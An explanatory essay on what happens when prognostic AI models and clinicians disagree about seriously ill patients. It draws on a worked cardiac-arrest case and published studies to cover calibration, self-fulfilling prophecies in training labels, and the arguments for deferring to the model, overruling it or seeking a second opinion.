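# When medical AI predictions and clinicians disagree: second opinions and team review

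## What does it mean for a model and a clinician to disagree?

Hospitals use software to estimate whether a seriously ill patient will survive, recover or deteriorate. Physicians and nurses make the same judgements from examination and experience, and relatives have their own expectations. Sometimes these views conflict. The conflict matters most in intensive care, where a view about a patient's chances can decide whether treatment continues.

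In an invented case, a 61-year-old man collapses at home when his heart stops. A neighbour starts chest compressions, and an ambulance crew restarts his heart after 35 minutes. Three days later he is still unconscious in intensive care. A prediction model puts his chance of a good recovery at 15%, while the physician in charge thinks it is about 50%. His wife and daughter expect him to recover and want to know when rehabilitation can start.

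It is too early to ask who is right, because it is not yet clear whether the clinicians and the model disagree. If they do, the remedy depends on what they disagree about.

### What the model's number means

A prediction model is software that uses patient data to estimate, usually as a probability, whether a patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or will have a particular outcome later (a prognostic model). The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting research on such models, calls the inputs "predictors", such as the patient's age, a blood pressure reading or a feature of a scan.

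A prognosis is a judgement about how a patient's illness will develop. A diagnosis concerns a fact that already holds, so a better scan or a biopsy can often settle it, whereas a prognosis concerns an event that has not happened. Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* that other events can still interfere with the predicted one. One such event is the treatment that staff go on to give or stop giving.

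*Explainable machine learning for neurological outcome prediction in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest survivors* (Bamodu, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a real model close to the invented case. The researchers trained it on 1,050 Korean patients who remained comatose after a cardiac arrest outside hospital, then tested it on 393 patients in Taiwan. It uses 18 predictors, all available at about the time the heart restarts. They include age, earlier illnesses, the first heart rhythm, the minutes until circulation returned, the dose of adrenaline and a score for how the patient moves when stimulated. The model estimates the probability that the patient will leave hospital with good brain function or only moderate disability. In Taiwan, 90 patients received an estimate below 5%, and one of them recovered well.

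There are two separate ways to judge how good such a model is. One is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Suppose two patients who later recover had estimates of 60% and 30%, and two who do not recover had 40% and 10%. Pairing each recovered patient with each unrecovered one gives four pairs, and in three of them the recovered patient had the higher estimate. The usual measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is this proportion, here 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The model of Bamodu and colleagues scored 0.925 on the Korean patients and 0.852 on the Taiwanese patients.

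Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients each a 15% chance of recovery, about 15 should recover. If 30 recover, its estimates are too low, even if it ranks patients well. Halving all four estimates in the example above, to 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, changes every probability but leaves the AUROC at 0.75.

Poor calibration can change how many people are selected for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of heart disease risk that other researchers had tested on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so they ranked patients practically equally well. Yet at the traditional treatment threshold of a 20% risk over ten years, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham 206, because NICE Framingham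 overestimated the risk. Calibration can also worsen when a model moves to a new hospital or country. A model from a place where the outcome is common may give estimates that are too high where it is rare. Bamodu and colleagues found reasonable calibration in Taiwan even though 23.2% of their patients there recovered well, compared with 32.4% in Korea. A physician elsewhere who reads "15%" on a screen would still want to know whether anyone has checked the model's estimates on local patients.

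### When the conflict is only apparent

A model's probability and a physician's yes-or-no judgement can sound opposed when they are not. "I don't expect him to wake up" and "he could still recover" are both consistent with an estimated 15% chance of recovery. "I am not giving up on him" is a decision about treatment, which a physician can defend at 15% as well as at 50%.

The man's recovery or death will not show whose estimate was right either. Even if he recovers, the 15% estimate may have been correct, since it implies that about 15 in 100 such patients will recover. Beil and colleagues argue that for an individual case there is no objective difference between a predicted mortality of 10% and one of 90%. That seems too strong, because a physician who treated the two figures as interchangeable would repeatedly prepare the wrong families for bad news.

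Sometimes a model and a clinician give different probabilities because they are estimating different outcomes. In the Korean data, 54.0% of patients left hospital alive, but only 32.4% did so with a good recovery. If a daughter asks whether her father will live and the model estimates his chance of a good recovery, the answer to her question and the model's estimate can therefore differ by more than 20 percentage points without any disagreement about his prognosis. The estimates can also refer to different times. The physician's 50% might refer to the man's condition in six months, while a model like that of Bamodu and colleagues estimates his condition on the day he leaves hospital.

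A disagreement, properly speaking, is a case in which the model's output and the clinician's own judgement point to different conclusions or actions. Suppose, then, that the physician means exactly what the model estimates, a good recovery by discharge, and still thinks 50%. (Even so, the gap may change nothing in practice if both figures fall on the same side of the treatment threshold, the probability at which a different action becomes the better one.)

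### Four sources of disagreement

The disagreement can come from different evidence, different weighting of the same evidence, different values, or error. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) similarly separate disputes over evidence, weight and values in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. Error needs its own category because it calls for correction more than discussion.

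**Different evidence.** By the third day, the physician has evidence that was not available to a model limited to the first hour. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026) lists the signs of poor outcome in the 2025 European guidelines. These include absent pupil and corneal reflexes, certain patterns on an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity), high blood levels of a marker of brain injury, and widespread damage on a brain scan. The guidelines require two independent signs in a patient still comatose after 72 hours before physicians call the prognosis poor. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed an earlier analysis by the same researchers that supports this requirement. The analysis pooled more than 4,000 patients from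 four studies and found that any two of the routine methods identified poor outcomes accurately, while one alone was unreliable. A patient whose tests point neither way counts as indeterminate, and *The neurological phoenix* (2026) says such patients need prolonged observation.

In the invented case, the man's pupils react to light and his EEG shows none of the worst patterns. The model's 15% may have been a fair estimate on the first day but now be out of date. Conversely, the model may have used information the physician lacks, such as an ambulance record the physician never opened.

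A model and a clinician can also disagree because they weigh the same evidence differently. Suppose both have all the relevant facts, including the 35 minutes without circulation, the neighbour's compressions and the man's age. In Bamodu and colleagues' model, the estimated chance of recovery drops steeply over the first 20 minutes without circulation and levels off after about 50, so 35 minutes counts heavily against him. A physician who remembers patients waking after long resuscitations may give more weight to the neighbour having started compressions straight away.

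When Bamodu and colleagues ran an ordinary regression on the Korean patients, each extra minute was associated with about 4% lower odds of a good recovery. The same regression on the Taiwanese patients found no effect of time. A physician who trained in one place and a model trained in another could therefore weigh time differently, even if the physician and the model's developers were careful. Data from enough suitable patients would show which weighting predicts better.

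**Different values or tolerance of risk.** Suppose next that the physician rereads the chart and accepts the 15%, but still wants to continue for another week because stopping is irreversible and a chance of roughly one in seven seems worth the burden. A colleague accepts the same figure but would stop, believing that the man would dread survival with severe brain damage more than death. More data on prognosis might not settle their disagreement because, as Beil and colleagues argue, data from a model cannot by themselves resolve a dispute about how to act on a probability. What the man would have wanted matters more here than either physician's temperament.

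Values also enter the software through the people who build it. Bamodu and colleagues count both death and severe disability as unfavourable outcomes. This is a common convention in the field, but the man's wife might not share it. If the screen shows "poor prognosis" instead of a number, somebody has also chosen the threshold. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* (2026), a technical design for connecting models to hospital records, lists an unsuitable threshold among the things a clinician's disagreement may reveal.

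The disagreement may come from a **plain error** on either side. Suppose a nurse scored the man's movement as "none" while he was still under a muscle-blocking drug. The score was accurate but useless as a sign of brain injury, and the model used it like any other score. *Neuroprognostication After Extracorporeal Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2026), which covers patients whose resuscitation involved a machine that takes over the circulation, warns that sedation and muscle-blocking drugs frequently limit the examination in the first 24 hours. The software may also have pulled the record of another patient with the same surname. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence* treats such a mix-up as a technical failure for the hospital to correct, and distinguishes it from a clinician's reasonable decision to depart from a correct result. The physician can also make a mistake, such as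 taking a reflex for a deliberate movement or reading 35 minutes as 15.

Figures on how often each source of disagreement occurs are hard to find for prognosis in intensive care, but some exist for breast cancer treatment. *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience* (2023) sorted 1,265 cases in which physicians' decisions differed from those of a decision-support system. Differences in treatment strategy accounted for 68.1%, and in 10.0% the physician had missed or misread important information. In the remaining 21.9%, the physician had misjudged whether the two decisions matched. The classification had no category for software mistakes, so it does not show how often the system was at fault.

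Some disagreements reflect a hard case more than a fault on either side. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* (2026) compared how language models and anaesthetists graded patients' illness before surgery, based on short written descriptions. The models and the anaesthetists differed mainly on cases where the anaesthetists also disagreed with one another. The study didn't test them on patients at the bedside, but its result is a reason not to treat every disagreement as evidence that the model is wrong. Two physicians might also have been 35 points apart on the man in the invented case.

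### Second opinions and team meetings without AI

Medicine had ways of handling doubt and disagreement long before prediction software. A second opinion is an assessment of the same patient by another qualified human clinician. According to Healthwatch Peterborough's *Getting a second opinion about your care* (2025), a guide for patients in England, patients may want one because they are unsure about a diagnosis, have questions about a treatment plan, or want reassurance before a decision. Royal Free London's *Changing your NHS hospital doctor or asking second opinion* advises patients to first ask their own consultant to go over the diagnosis again, which may be all they need. It adds that patients have no legal right to a second opinion, but that staff rarely refuse to arrange one and the regulator requires doctors to respect a patient's right to seek one.

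Physicians consult each other in a similar way. The physician in the invented case might call a neurologist, who would read the notes, examine the man, look at the EEG and the scan, and give an opinion. That opinion is most useful when the neurologist forms it independently. A colleague who is asked "I think it's about 50%, do you agree?" can lean on the physician's estimate.

A multidisciplinary team meeting is a scheduled meeting where people from several professions discuss a patient and agree on a recommendation. For this man, it might include the intensive care physicians and nurses, the neurologist and a radiologist. Typically one of them presents the history and the others report their findings. The nurse who has spent three nights at the bedside may know something that nobody has written down, such as what the wife has said about her husband's wishes. The group then discusses the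 outlook and options, and the physician in charge takes its recommendation to the family.

All this takes time. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* (2026) contrasts emergencies, in which staff must act within minutes, with the slower work of reassessing a prognosis, talking to the family and considering what the patient values. There is usually time for a meeting about a man who has been unconscious for three days, but not about one whose blood pressure is collapsing.

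### The recommendation of Beil and colleagues

Beil and colleagues applied these familiar practices to prediction models in 2019, when by their account no AI system for prognosis was yet in routine medical use. They recommend that when a model's prediction differs from that of the medical staff, the staff seek additional human opinion, for example in a multidisciplinary team meeting. They recommend the same when staff disagree with patients or surrogates about how to interpret the results. (A surrogate is the person, usually a relative, who decides for a patient unable to do so.) They think the physician and the patient or surrogate should make the final decision together.

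The recommendation applies only if the model was appropriate and tested, which for Beil and colleagues includes knowing where its training data came from and how uncertain each prediction is. Bamodu and colleagues, for instance, left out patients with a previous stroke. If the man in the invented case had had a stroke two years earlier, their model's estimate for him would be untested, and the staff would have no reason to meet about it. Bamodu and colleagues also state that their model should not inform decisions to withdraw treatment.

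Beil and colleagues advise against relying on a single model, but they also observe that people can be asked to justify a conclusion when others doubt it, and that nobody had yet designed AI systems that supported a similar relationship. This is a reason to consult another person rather than a second model. Another clinician can explain why the reacting pupils matter and listen to the reply.

Beil and colleagues offered this as an ethical proposal and did not test it, for example by comparing patients whose disputed predictions went to a team with patients whose physicians decided alone. They make the recommendation in two sentences and do not specify who should give the additional opinion, whether that person should see the model's estimate beforehand, or what the staff should do if the new opinion matches neither the 15% nor the 50%.

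## Who turns out to be right about a disputed prognosis?

Beil and colleagues advise seeking another opinion when a physician and a model disagree. This advice makes most sense if neither is nearly always right in these disputes, since hospitals could otherwise ignore the models or skip a consultation that would mostly waste time. Most published comparisons do not show how often each is right when they disagree, because they report accuracy over all patients, including the many on whom physician and model agree.

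### Accuracy in the disputed cases

Suppose a model and a physician each make a yes-or-no prediction for the same 100 patients. The model is correct for 90 patients and the physician for 85. If the physician's 15 mistakes include all 10 of the model's, they disagree on only five patients, and the model is correct for all five. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 25 patients, and the physician is correct for 10 of them. A hospital that knows only the two totals can't tell whether the physician is right in none of the disagreements or in 40% of them.

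Outcomes also tend to be harder to predict for disputed patients. In *Using machine learning to improve risk prediction*, Kilic, Dochtermann and colleagues (2021) compared two models using data on 16,120 patients who had received an implanted pump to support a failing heart. One model used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and the other used machine learning. Each sorted patients into low, intermediate or high risk of dying within 90 days. For the two thirds of test patients whom both models put in the same group, the AUROCs were 0.752 for logistic regression and 0.772 for machine learning. For the remaining third, they fell to 0.536 and 0.623, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Part of that fall is expected, because two models are most likely to disagree about patients near the border between groups, who have similar risks and are hard to rank.

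The machine-learning model was still the better guide in those disputes. The observed death rate fell within the range the model had assigned for all six combinations of conflicting groups at 90 days, and for four of the six at one year. But the model ranked the disputed patients less well than its overall AUROC of 0.740 would suggest.

### Discharge from intensive care

Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, followed what happened to patients after a model and physicians disagreed. The question was whether a patient could leave medical intensive care at the Cleveland Clinic in the United States without being readmitted to intensive care or dying within 72 hours. They trained the model on vital signs, laboratory results and treatments from 17,852 admissions between 2015 and 2019. They then compared its predictions with the decisions physicians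 had made at 8:30 each morning in April and May 2020, covering 1,986 patient-days (one patient on one day).

Physicians and the model agreed on 84.5% of those days. On 187 days the model favoured discharge and the physician kept the patient, and on 120 days the physician discharged a patient whom the model did not rate as ready. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because on 1,590 of the 1,679 days of agreement both favoured keeping the patient. Both favoured discharge on only 89 of the 396 days when at least one of them did.

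Patients who left against the model's prediction had 2.23 times the risk of readmission or death within 72 hours compared with patients the model rated as ready (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.9). The abstract gives 2.32, which fits the interval better, and the discussion mentions a sevenfold difference, which is outside the interval. At 48 hours the ratio was 2.01 (0.88 to 4.58), which is compatible with no difference.

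Only 30 patients in the whole 2020 group died or returned to intensive care within 72 hours, so a few different outcomes would have changed the ratio substantially. The result is compatible with a risk anywhere from 10% higher to almost five times as high. It suggests that the model's predictions captured some risk that the discharge decisions did not reflect. It can't show that a longer stay would have prevented the harm, or that the physicians overlooked the danger, since some may have seen it but needed the bed.

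There is no matching test for the 187 days on which the physician was more cautious, because those patients stayed. Instead, Wu and colleagues reviewed the charts for 307 disputed days. On 63% of them, the patient was medically ready to go, and most of these patients left later the same day, so the physician and the model differed by only hours. On 20%, there was a clinical reason to stay, such as a planned procedure, a new fever or delirium. On 9%, the physician wanted to watch the patient for longer, for example after taking out a breathing tube. The other 8% were data errors, in which the patient was on dialysis, high levels of oxygen or drugs to support blood pressure when the model made its prediction. These shares are approximate, because Wu and colleagues describe all 307 as days on which the physician held the patient back, but their counts give only 187 such days.

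### Oncologists and a model at City of Hope

*Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) is an older study of three-month survival predictions at the City of Hope cancer centre in California. It included 74 oncology clinicians, 17 of whom were advanced practice clinicians rather than physicians. Whenever one of them ordered a new treatment for a patient whose cancer had spread, the researchers asked whether they would be surprised if the patient died within the next three months. A model made its own predictions, which the clinicians did not see, without using their answers. Between December 2019 and August 2021, the researchers collected 3,099 pairs of predictions for 2,041 patients.

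The researchers set the model's threshold so that it caught the same share of deaths as the oncologists, about 30%. Of the patients the model flagged, 60.0% died within three months, compared with 34.8% of those the oncologists flagged. The model also did better for breast cancer (53.2% against 36.5%) and gastrointestinal cancer (43.8% against 32.5%). Its figure was higher for lung, genitourinary and rare cancers too, but Zachariah and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. These groups were smaller and the estimates imprecise, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage. The model's overall advantage depended on patients who were close to death. When the researchers left out visits in the last 36 days of life, the model and the oncologists did about equally well.

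Zachariah and colleagues do not report the disputed predictions separately, but their percentages are enough to reconstruct them roughly:

| Who expected death within three months | Number of predictions | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Both | about 86 | 69% |
| Model only | about 134 | 55% |
| Oncologist only | about 316 | 26% |
| Neither | about 2,563 | 10% |

On these figures, the model was right in about two thirds of some 450 disputes. The oncologists' warnings were still useful, because 26% of patients died when only the oncologist expected death, compared with 10% when neither the oncologist nor the model did. A physician who simply deferred to the model would have missed this higher risk.

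The wording of the question also makes the oncologists look less accurate than they were. A physician can think a death unlikely and still not be surprised by it. A physician who answered "no, I would not be surprised" about a patient with a 25% risk of dying had not made a mistake, even though three out of four such patients would survive.

### Combining the two estimates

One way to combine a clinician and a model is to act only when they agree. At City of Hope, predictions of death were more reliable when the two agreed, and 68.6% of those joint predictions were correct. But they identified only 12.5% of all deaths, so a hospital that used them to decide whom to talk to about end-of-life care would have missed seven in eight of the patients who died.

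Another way is to show clinicians the model's estimate and let them revise theirs. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* describes a randomised experiment with three written cases. Clinicians' estimates of life expectancy were accurate 54.9% of the time without the model, and seeing its prediction raised this by about 21 percentage points. Giving the absolute estimate raised accuracy by 27 points, while giving the risk only in relation to a reference point made no measurable difference. With only three written cases, the experiment can't show how often a clinician would have been right to resist the model.

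Working only from written material may put clinicians at a disadvantage. Van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, asked four hospital physicians in Maastricht to predict which of 100 emergency patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would die within 31 days. The model's AUROC was 0.85 and the physicians' was 0.74. Only 13 of the patients died, so detecting one more or one fewer death changed the share detected by almost eight percentage points. The physicians also worked from simulated records and never saw the patients. In the invented case of the man in a coma, the physician disputed the 15% largely because of what the examination showed.

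### Why success in diagnosis does not carry over

All these models are much simpler than the best AI systems of 2026. In October of that year, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it selects questions about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results come in, using a simulated panel of clinical experts. A Korean news report, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), states that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, whereas in a hospital such hard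 cases would normally go to specialists or a team.

This large gap is a good reason to take a diagnostic system seriously when it contradicts a generalist, but it is much weaker evidence about who is right in a disputed prognosis. Every case in the simulation had a known correct answer, so the researchers could mark each diagnosis right or wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what happened to patients. Better questions and tests can improve a prognosis too, but the outcome hasn't happened yet, so even the best possible forecast might be no more definite than a 40% chance.

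A physician's expectation that a patient will die can lead to the death, but a radiologist's suspicion of a tumour cannot cause one. This is part of the reason that breast screening offers cleaner evidence on disagreements.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

A poor prognosis becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy when it comes true because staff limited treatment in response to it. If they withdraw a ventilator or decide against dialysis, for example, and the patient dies, the death appears to confirm the prognosis.

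Suppose 100 patients receive a poor prognosis. Staff withdraw treatment from 80 of them, and all 80 die. The other 20 continue treatment, and four recover. In the records, the prognosis will look correct for the 80 patients who died after withdrawal and the 16 who continued treatment but did not recover, a total of 96 out of 100.

But the 80 deaths did not test the prediction, because those patients' treatment had stopped. If they had continued treatment and fared like the other 20, one in five of them, or 16 people, would have recovered instead of dying. Counting the four who did recover, the prognosis would then have been wrong for 20 patients, making it 80% correct rather than 96%.

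That calculation assumes the two groups were alike, and they probably were not, because staff are more likely to withdraw treatment from the patients who look worst. If only 5% of the 80 would have recovered, the prognosis would have been 92% correct, and if none would have, the 96% figure is accurate. The records are identical in all three cases, so a larger database of the same kind would not show which one is true.

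Self-fulfilling prophecies also bias judgments about who was right. Suppose a physician expects a patient to die while a model gives a 40% chance of recovery. If staff follow the physician and withdraw treatment, the patient dies and the physician appears right. When the physician is the hopeful one, as in the invented case, treatment continues and the outcome can count against either estimate. A simple tally of disputed prognoses would therefore make pessimistic physicians look more accurate than they are. Wu and colleagues could compare outcomes after discharge because the discharged patients could still do well or badly. After cardiac arrest, withdrawing treatment often rules out a good outcome. In *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, staff withdrew treatment from 69 patients because of a neurological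 prognosis, and 68 of them died in hospital.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 international experts how many patients who died after a cardiac arrest might have recovered. Of 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation at one American centre, 1,431 died after staff withdrew treatment, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included deaths from organ failure or another arrest because staff might have held back some treatments. At least three experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

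All the experts put the chance of recovery below 1% in 36.2% of cases, and at least one put it at 1% or more in the other 63.8%. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in only 14.2% of cases, and all of them did in just 18 of the 1,431 cases. By these estimates, the 20% recovery rate in the worked example would be far too high for most such patients.

The experts' estimates could be too low or too high. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made death seem more inevitable than it was. They had also trained in hospitals where early withdrawal is common, so the self-fulfilling prophecy may have shaped their expectations. In 47.9% of cases, they disagreed about whether the chance was below 1%. Experts from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere, which might reflect local knowledge or a wish to believe that the original decisions were right.

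### How the prophecy enters a model's training data

A model learns from the predictors and outcomes recorded for past patients. If staff withdraw treatment from everyone with a certain EEG pattern, all of those patients die, and a model trained on their records will predict death for anyone with the pattern. That prediction reflects what physicians used to do, but it gives the next physician an apparently independent reason to withdraw treatment too.

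Outcome labels often don't distinguish patients who died despite full treatment from those who died after staff stopped it. For example, in *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness*, Bogdan, Salim and colleagues (2026) trained exploratory models on 108 patients, using death in intensive care or transfer to a ward as the outcome.

Leaving out the patients with uncertain outcomes creates a different error. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients, using the expert estimates that Elmer and colleagues had collected. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Of the 1,068 whose outcome was known, 726 had recovered, a much higher share than an intensive care physician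 would expect. A model trained only on those 1,068 estimated chances of recovery for the uncertain patients that differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average.

Shen and colleagues then trained other versions of the model to also match the experts' estimates for the uncertain patients. The closest version differed from those estimates by only about five points. Its AUROC on the patients with known outcomes was 0.884, nearly the same as the original's 0.882. A hospital comparing the two versions on discrimination would have seen no reason to prefer either, even though they would give the same patient very different chances.

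Matching the experts more closely made the model's predictions worse for the patients with known outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. It rose from 0.116 to 0.407, when giving everyone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. The model had become too pessimistic about almost everybody, including people who did recover. A milder version differed from the experts by 12 points and had a Brier score of 0.230. No setting is obviously correct, because nobody knows how accurate the experts were. So when a model gives the man in the invented case 15%, the figure depends partly on a choice its developers made about patients who died years earlier.

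Checking a model after a hospital starts using it may not reveal that its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours are more likely to be alive in six months. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital reserves a therapy with severe side effects for patients with good predicted survival. But the patients who would have benefited are those with fast-growing tumours. Without the therapy they die early, as the model predicted, so the model still appears to distinguish well between patients who survive and those who die.

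### How researchers try to reduce the bias

The simplest precaution is to wait. The protocol in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* rules out withdrawing treatment before 72 hours if the only reason is a poor neurological prognosis. This protects patients who wake early, but some wake later. In the study by Elmer and colleagues, a quarter of the patients who recovered woke more than 91 hours after their cardiac arrest, but half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons had taken place by 76 hours.

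A formal assessment might encourage staff to wait longer before withdrawing treatment. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* analysed 1,829 patients from a large trial of cooling after cardiac arrest. Staff withdrew treatment at a median of 141 hours from patients who had a formal assessment under the trial's rules, and at 53 hours from those who had none. They withdrew treatment from 36% of patients in both groups. The assessment may not have caused the delay, because it took place at a median of 110 hours, and many patients whose treatment ended early would have died before they could be assessed.

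Researchers can also separate the person who makes the prognosis from the people who act on it. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes a trial in which an outside physician makes the prognosis without knowing which trial treatment the patient received, and gives no recommendation about withdrawing life support. This keeps enthusiasm for a treatment from biasing the prognosis. The prognosis can still be self-fulfilling if the treating team learns it and acts on it.

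A more direct approach is to study patients whose treatment continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and had no life-sustaining treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome (moderate disability at worst). Single unfavourable signs were misleading fairly often. In the first week, pupil and corneal reflexes were absent in five of the 29 patients who had a good outcome and a recorded reflex test. But no patient with two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days had a good outcome, which supports the European requirement for two independent signs.

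The researchers had excluded 39 patients because staff withdrew treatment early. These patients' test results were as bad as, or worse than, those of patients who did poorly, so it looks too optimistic to assume that they would have fared as well as patients whose treatment was not withdrawn. If all 39 would have had a poor outcome, the share of patients with a good outcome falls from 33% to 24%.

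These figures are also relevant to the man in the invented case, who is comatose on the third day with reacting pupils and none of the worst EEG patterns. Among the patients in Goetze and colleagues' study who had an EEG in the first week, 41 had none of the worst patterns, and 17 of those (41%) had a good outcome. That is closer to the physician's 50% than to the model's 15%. But the group is small and excludes patients whose treatment ended early. The 41% also describes recovery after a year, whereas the model's estimate is for the day he leaves hospital.

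## Should the clinician defer, overrule the model or ask a colleague?

Accuracy figures alone are not enough for a physician to decide what to do about a disputed prediction. At City of Hope, the model was right in about two thirds of the disputes and the oncologist in the other third, so always following either one would have led to errors. Ethicists have proposed three general policies, which Pozzi and colleagues call deference (adopt the model's conclusion), overruling (keep the clinician's) and the second opinion (ask another clinician). Most of the arguments about these policies were written with diagnosis in mind, and some are weaker when the dispute is about a prognosis.

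### Deference

Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same possible skin cancer differently and with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't see how the algorithm reached its result. As Pozzi and colleagues present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The dermatologist and the algorithm are about equally confident, and the dermatologist cannot inspect the algorithm's workings to break the tie.
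2. The developers probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several expert clinicians.
3. So disagreeing with the algorithm is something like disagreeing with several experts at once.
4. Therefore "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice".

Step 3 is not in the passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote, but the argument seems to need it. The conclusion is mild, and Grote and Berens also see drawbacks in relying on algorithms. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, cite their worry that physicians will become reluctant to make their own diagnoses.

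The argument does not transfer easily to prognosis. Bamodu and colleagues trained their cardiac arrest model on patient outcomes rather than expert opinions, so a physician who disagrees with it is not disagreeing with a panel of experts. Equal confidence is also a poor sign that a model and a clinician are equally reliable. A model that reports 90% confidence may be right only 70% of the time if it is poorly calibrated, and hardly anyone measures the calibration of individual dermatologists.

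Bjerring and Busch (2021) defend a stronger claim with a shorter argument:

1. A practitioner has a duty to base medical conclusions on the best available source of knowledge.
2. The AI system is a better source than the practitioner.
3. Therefore, when the two differ, the practitioner should adopt the system's conclusion.

They do not simply recommend this, because they think a practitioner who does her duty in this way "will end up violating central tenets of patient-centered medicine", and they fear a new kind of paternalism. Their position is better read as describing a conflict between a duty about what to believe and a duty about how to treat the patient. They also allow that a practitioner's know-how, the trained eye that comes with years of practice, may sometimes excuse her from following the system. Pozzi and colleagues focus on the word "excused", because it implies that clinicians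 should normally follow the system and must explain why when they don't.

Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate how accurate medical AI is. In diagnosis, this objection is weaker now that Microsoft's MAI-DxO has far outperformed generalist physicians on very hard cases. Their better objection is that a system can be more accurate on average and still lack something the clinician knows about this patient, such as how he looks or what he says about his symptoms. The system is then not the better source for this patient, even if it is for the hospital as a whole. The physician in the invented case has three days of evidence that a model limited to the first hour could not use, so Bjerring and Busch's argument does not oblige the physician to accept the model's 15%.

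The physician would have a duty to defer if they had nothing to add. Suppose the model had all the test results from the third day, had performed well on local patients, and still put the man's chances at 15%, while the physician could say only that he "seems like a fighter". Deferring would then seem reasonable, at least in estimating his chances.

### The final human say

The opposite policy starts from responsibility:

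1. Somebody must be answerable for a decision that affects a patient's life.
2. Only a human being can be answerable in this way.
3. Therefore a human being must have the final say, including the power to set the system's output aside.

Pozzi and colleagues find versions of this demand in guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, in the European Union's AI Act, and in the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles on AI. Under the declaration, "the final decision must be taken by a human being" when a decision affects a person's life, if time and circumstances permit.

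Patients and physicians both seem to want doctors to stay involved in decisions made with AI. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in Germany and the Netherlands who had an implanted defibrillator or a heart condition that might call for one. The researchers described four scenarios in which AI had a growing part in the decision to implant the device. Most participants thought that better risk prediction would mainly change the doctor's work, and all of them rejected the last scenario, in which there was no longer a doctor in the consulting room. Their unanimity is notable, although the group was small and made up of volunteers, many recruited through patient organisations. In a survey reported in eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians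 wanted to keep final authority over recommendations made with AI. Physicians have an obvious interest in that answer, and eMarketer also mentions health experts who argue that AI could give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI.

Giving clinicians the power to overrule a model does not settle when they should use it. Under one international guideline that Pozzi and colleagues quote, humans should be able to overrule AI predictions "when necessary", which leaves each user to decide when that is. A physician who distrusts computers and a physician who has found a real error can both appeal to it. As an example of harm from overruling a computer, Pozzi and colleagues cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, in which five people were seriously injured after a member of staff overrode a computerised safety system. The example is not medical, and they concede that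 researchers have hardly studied harm from overruling a medical system that was right.

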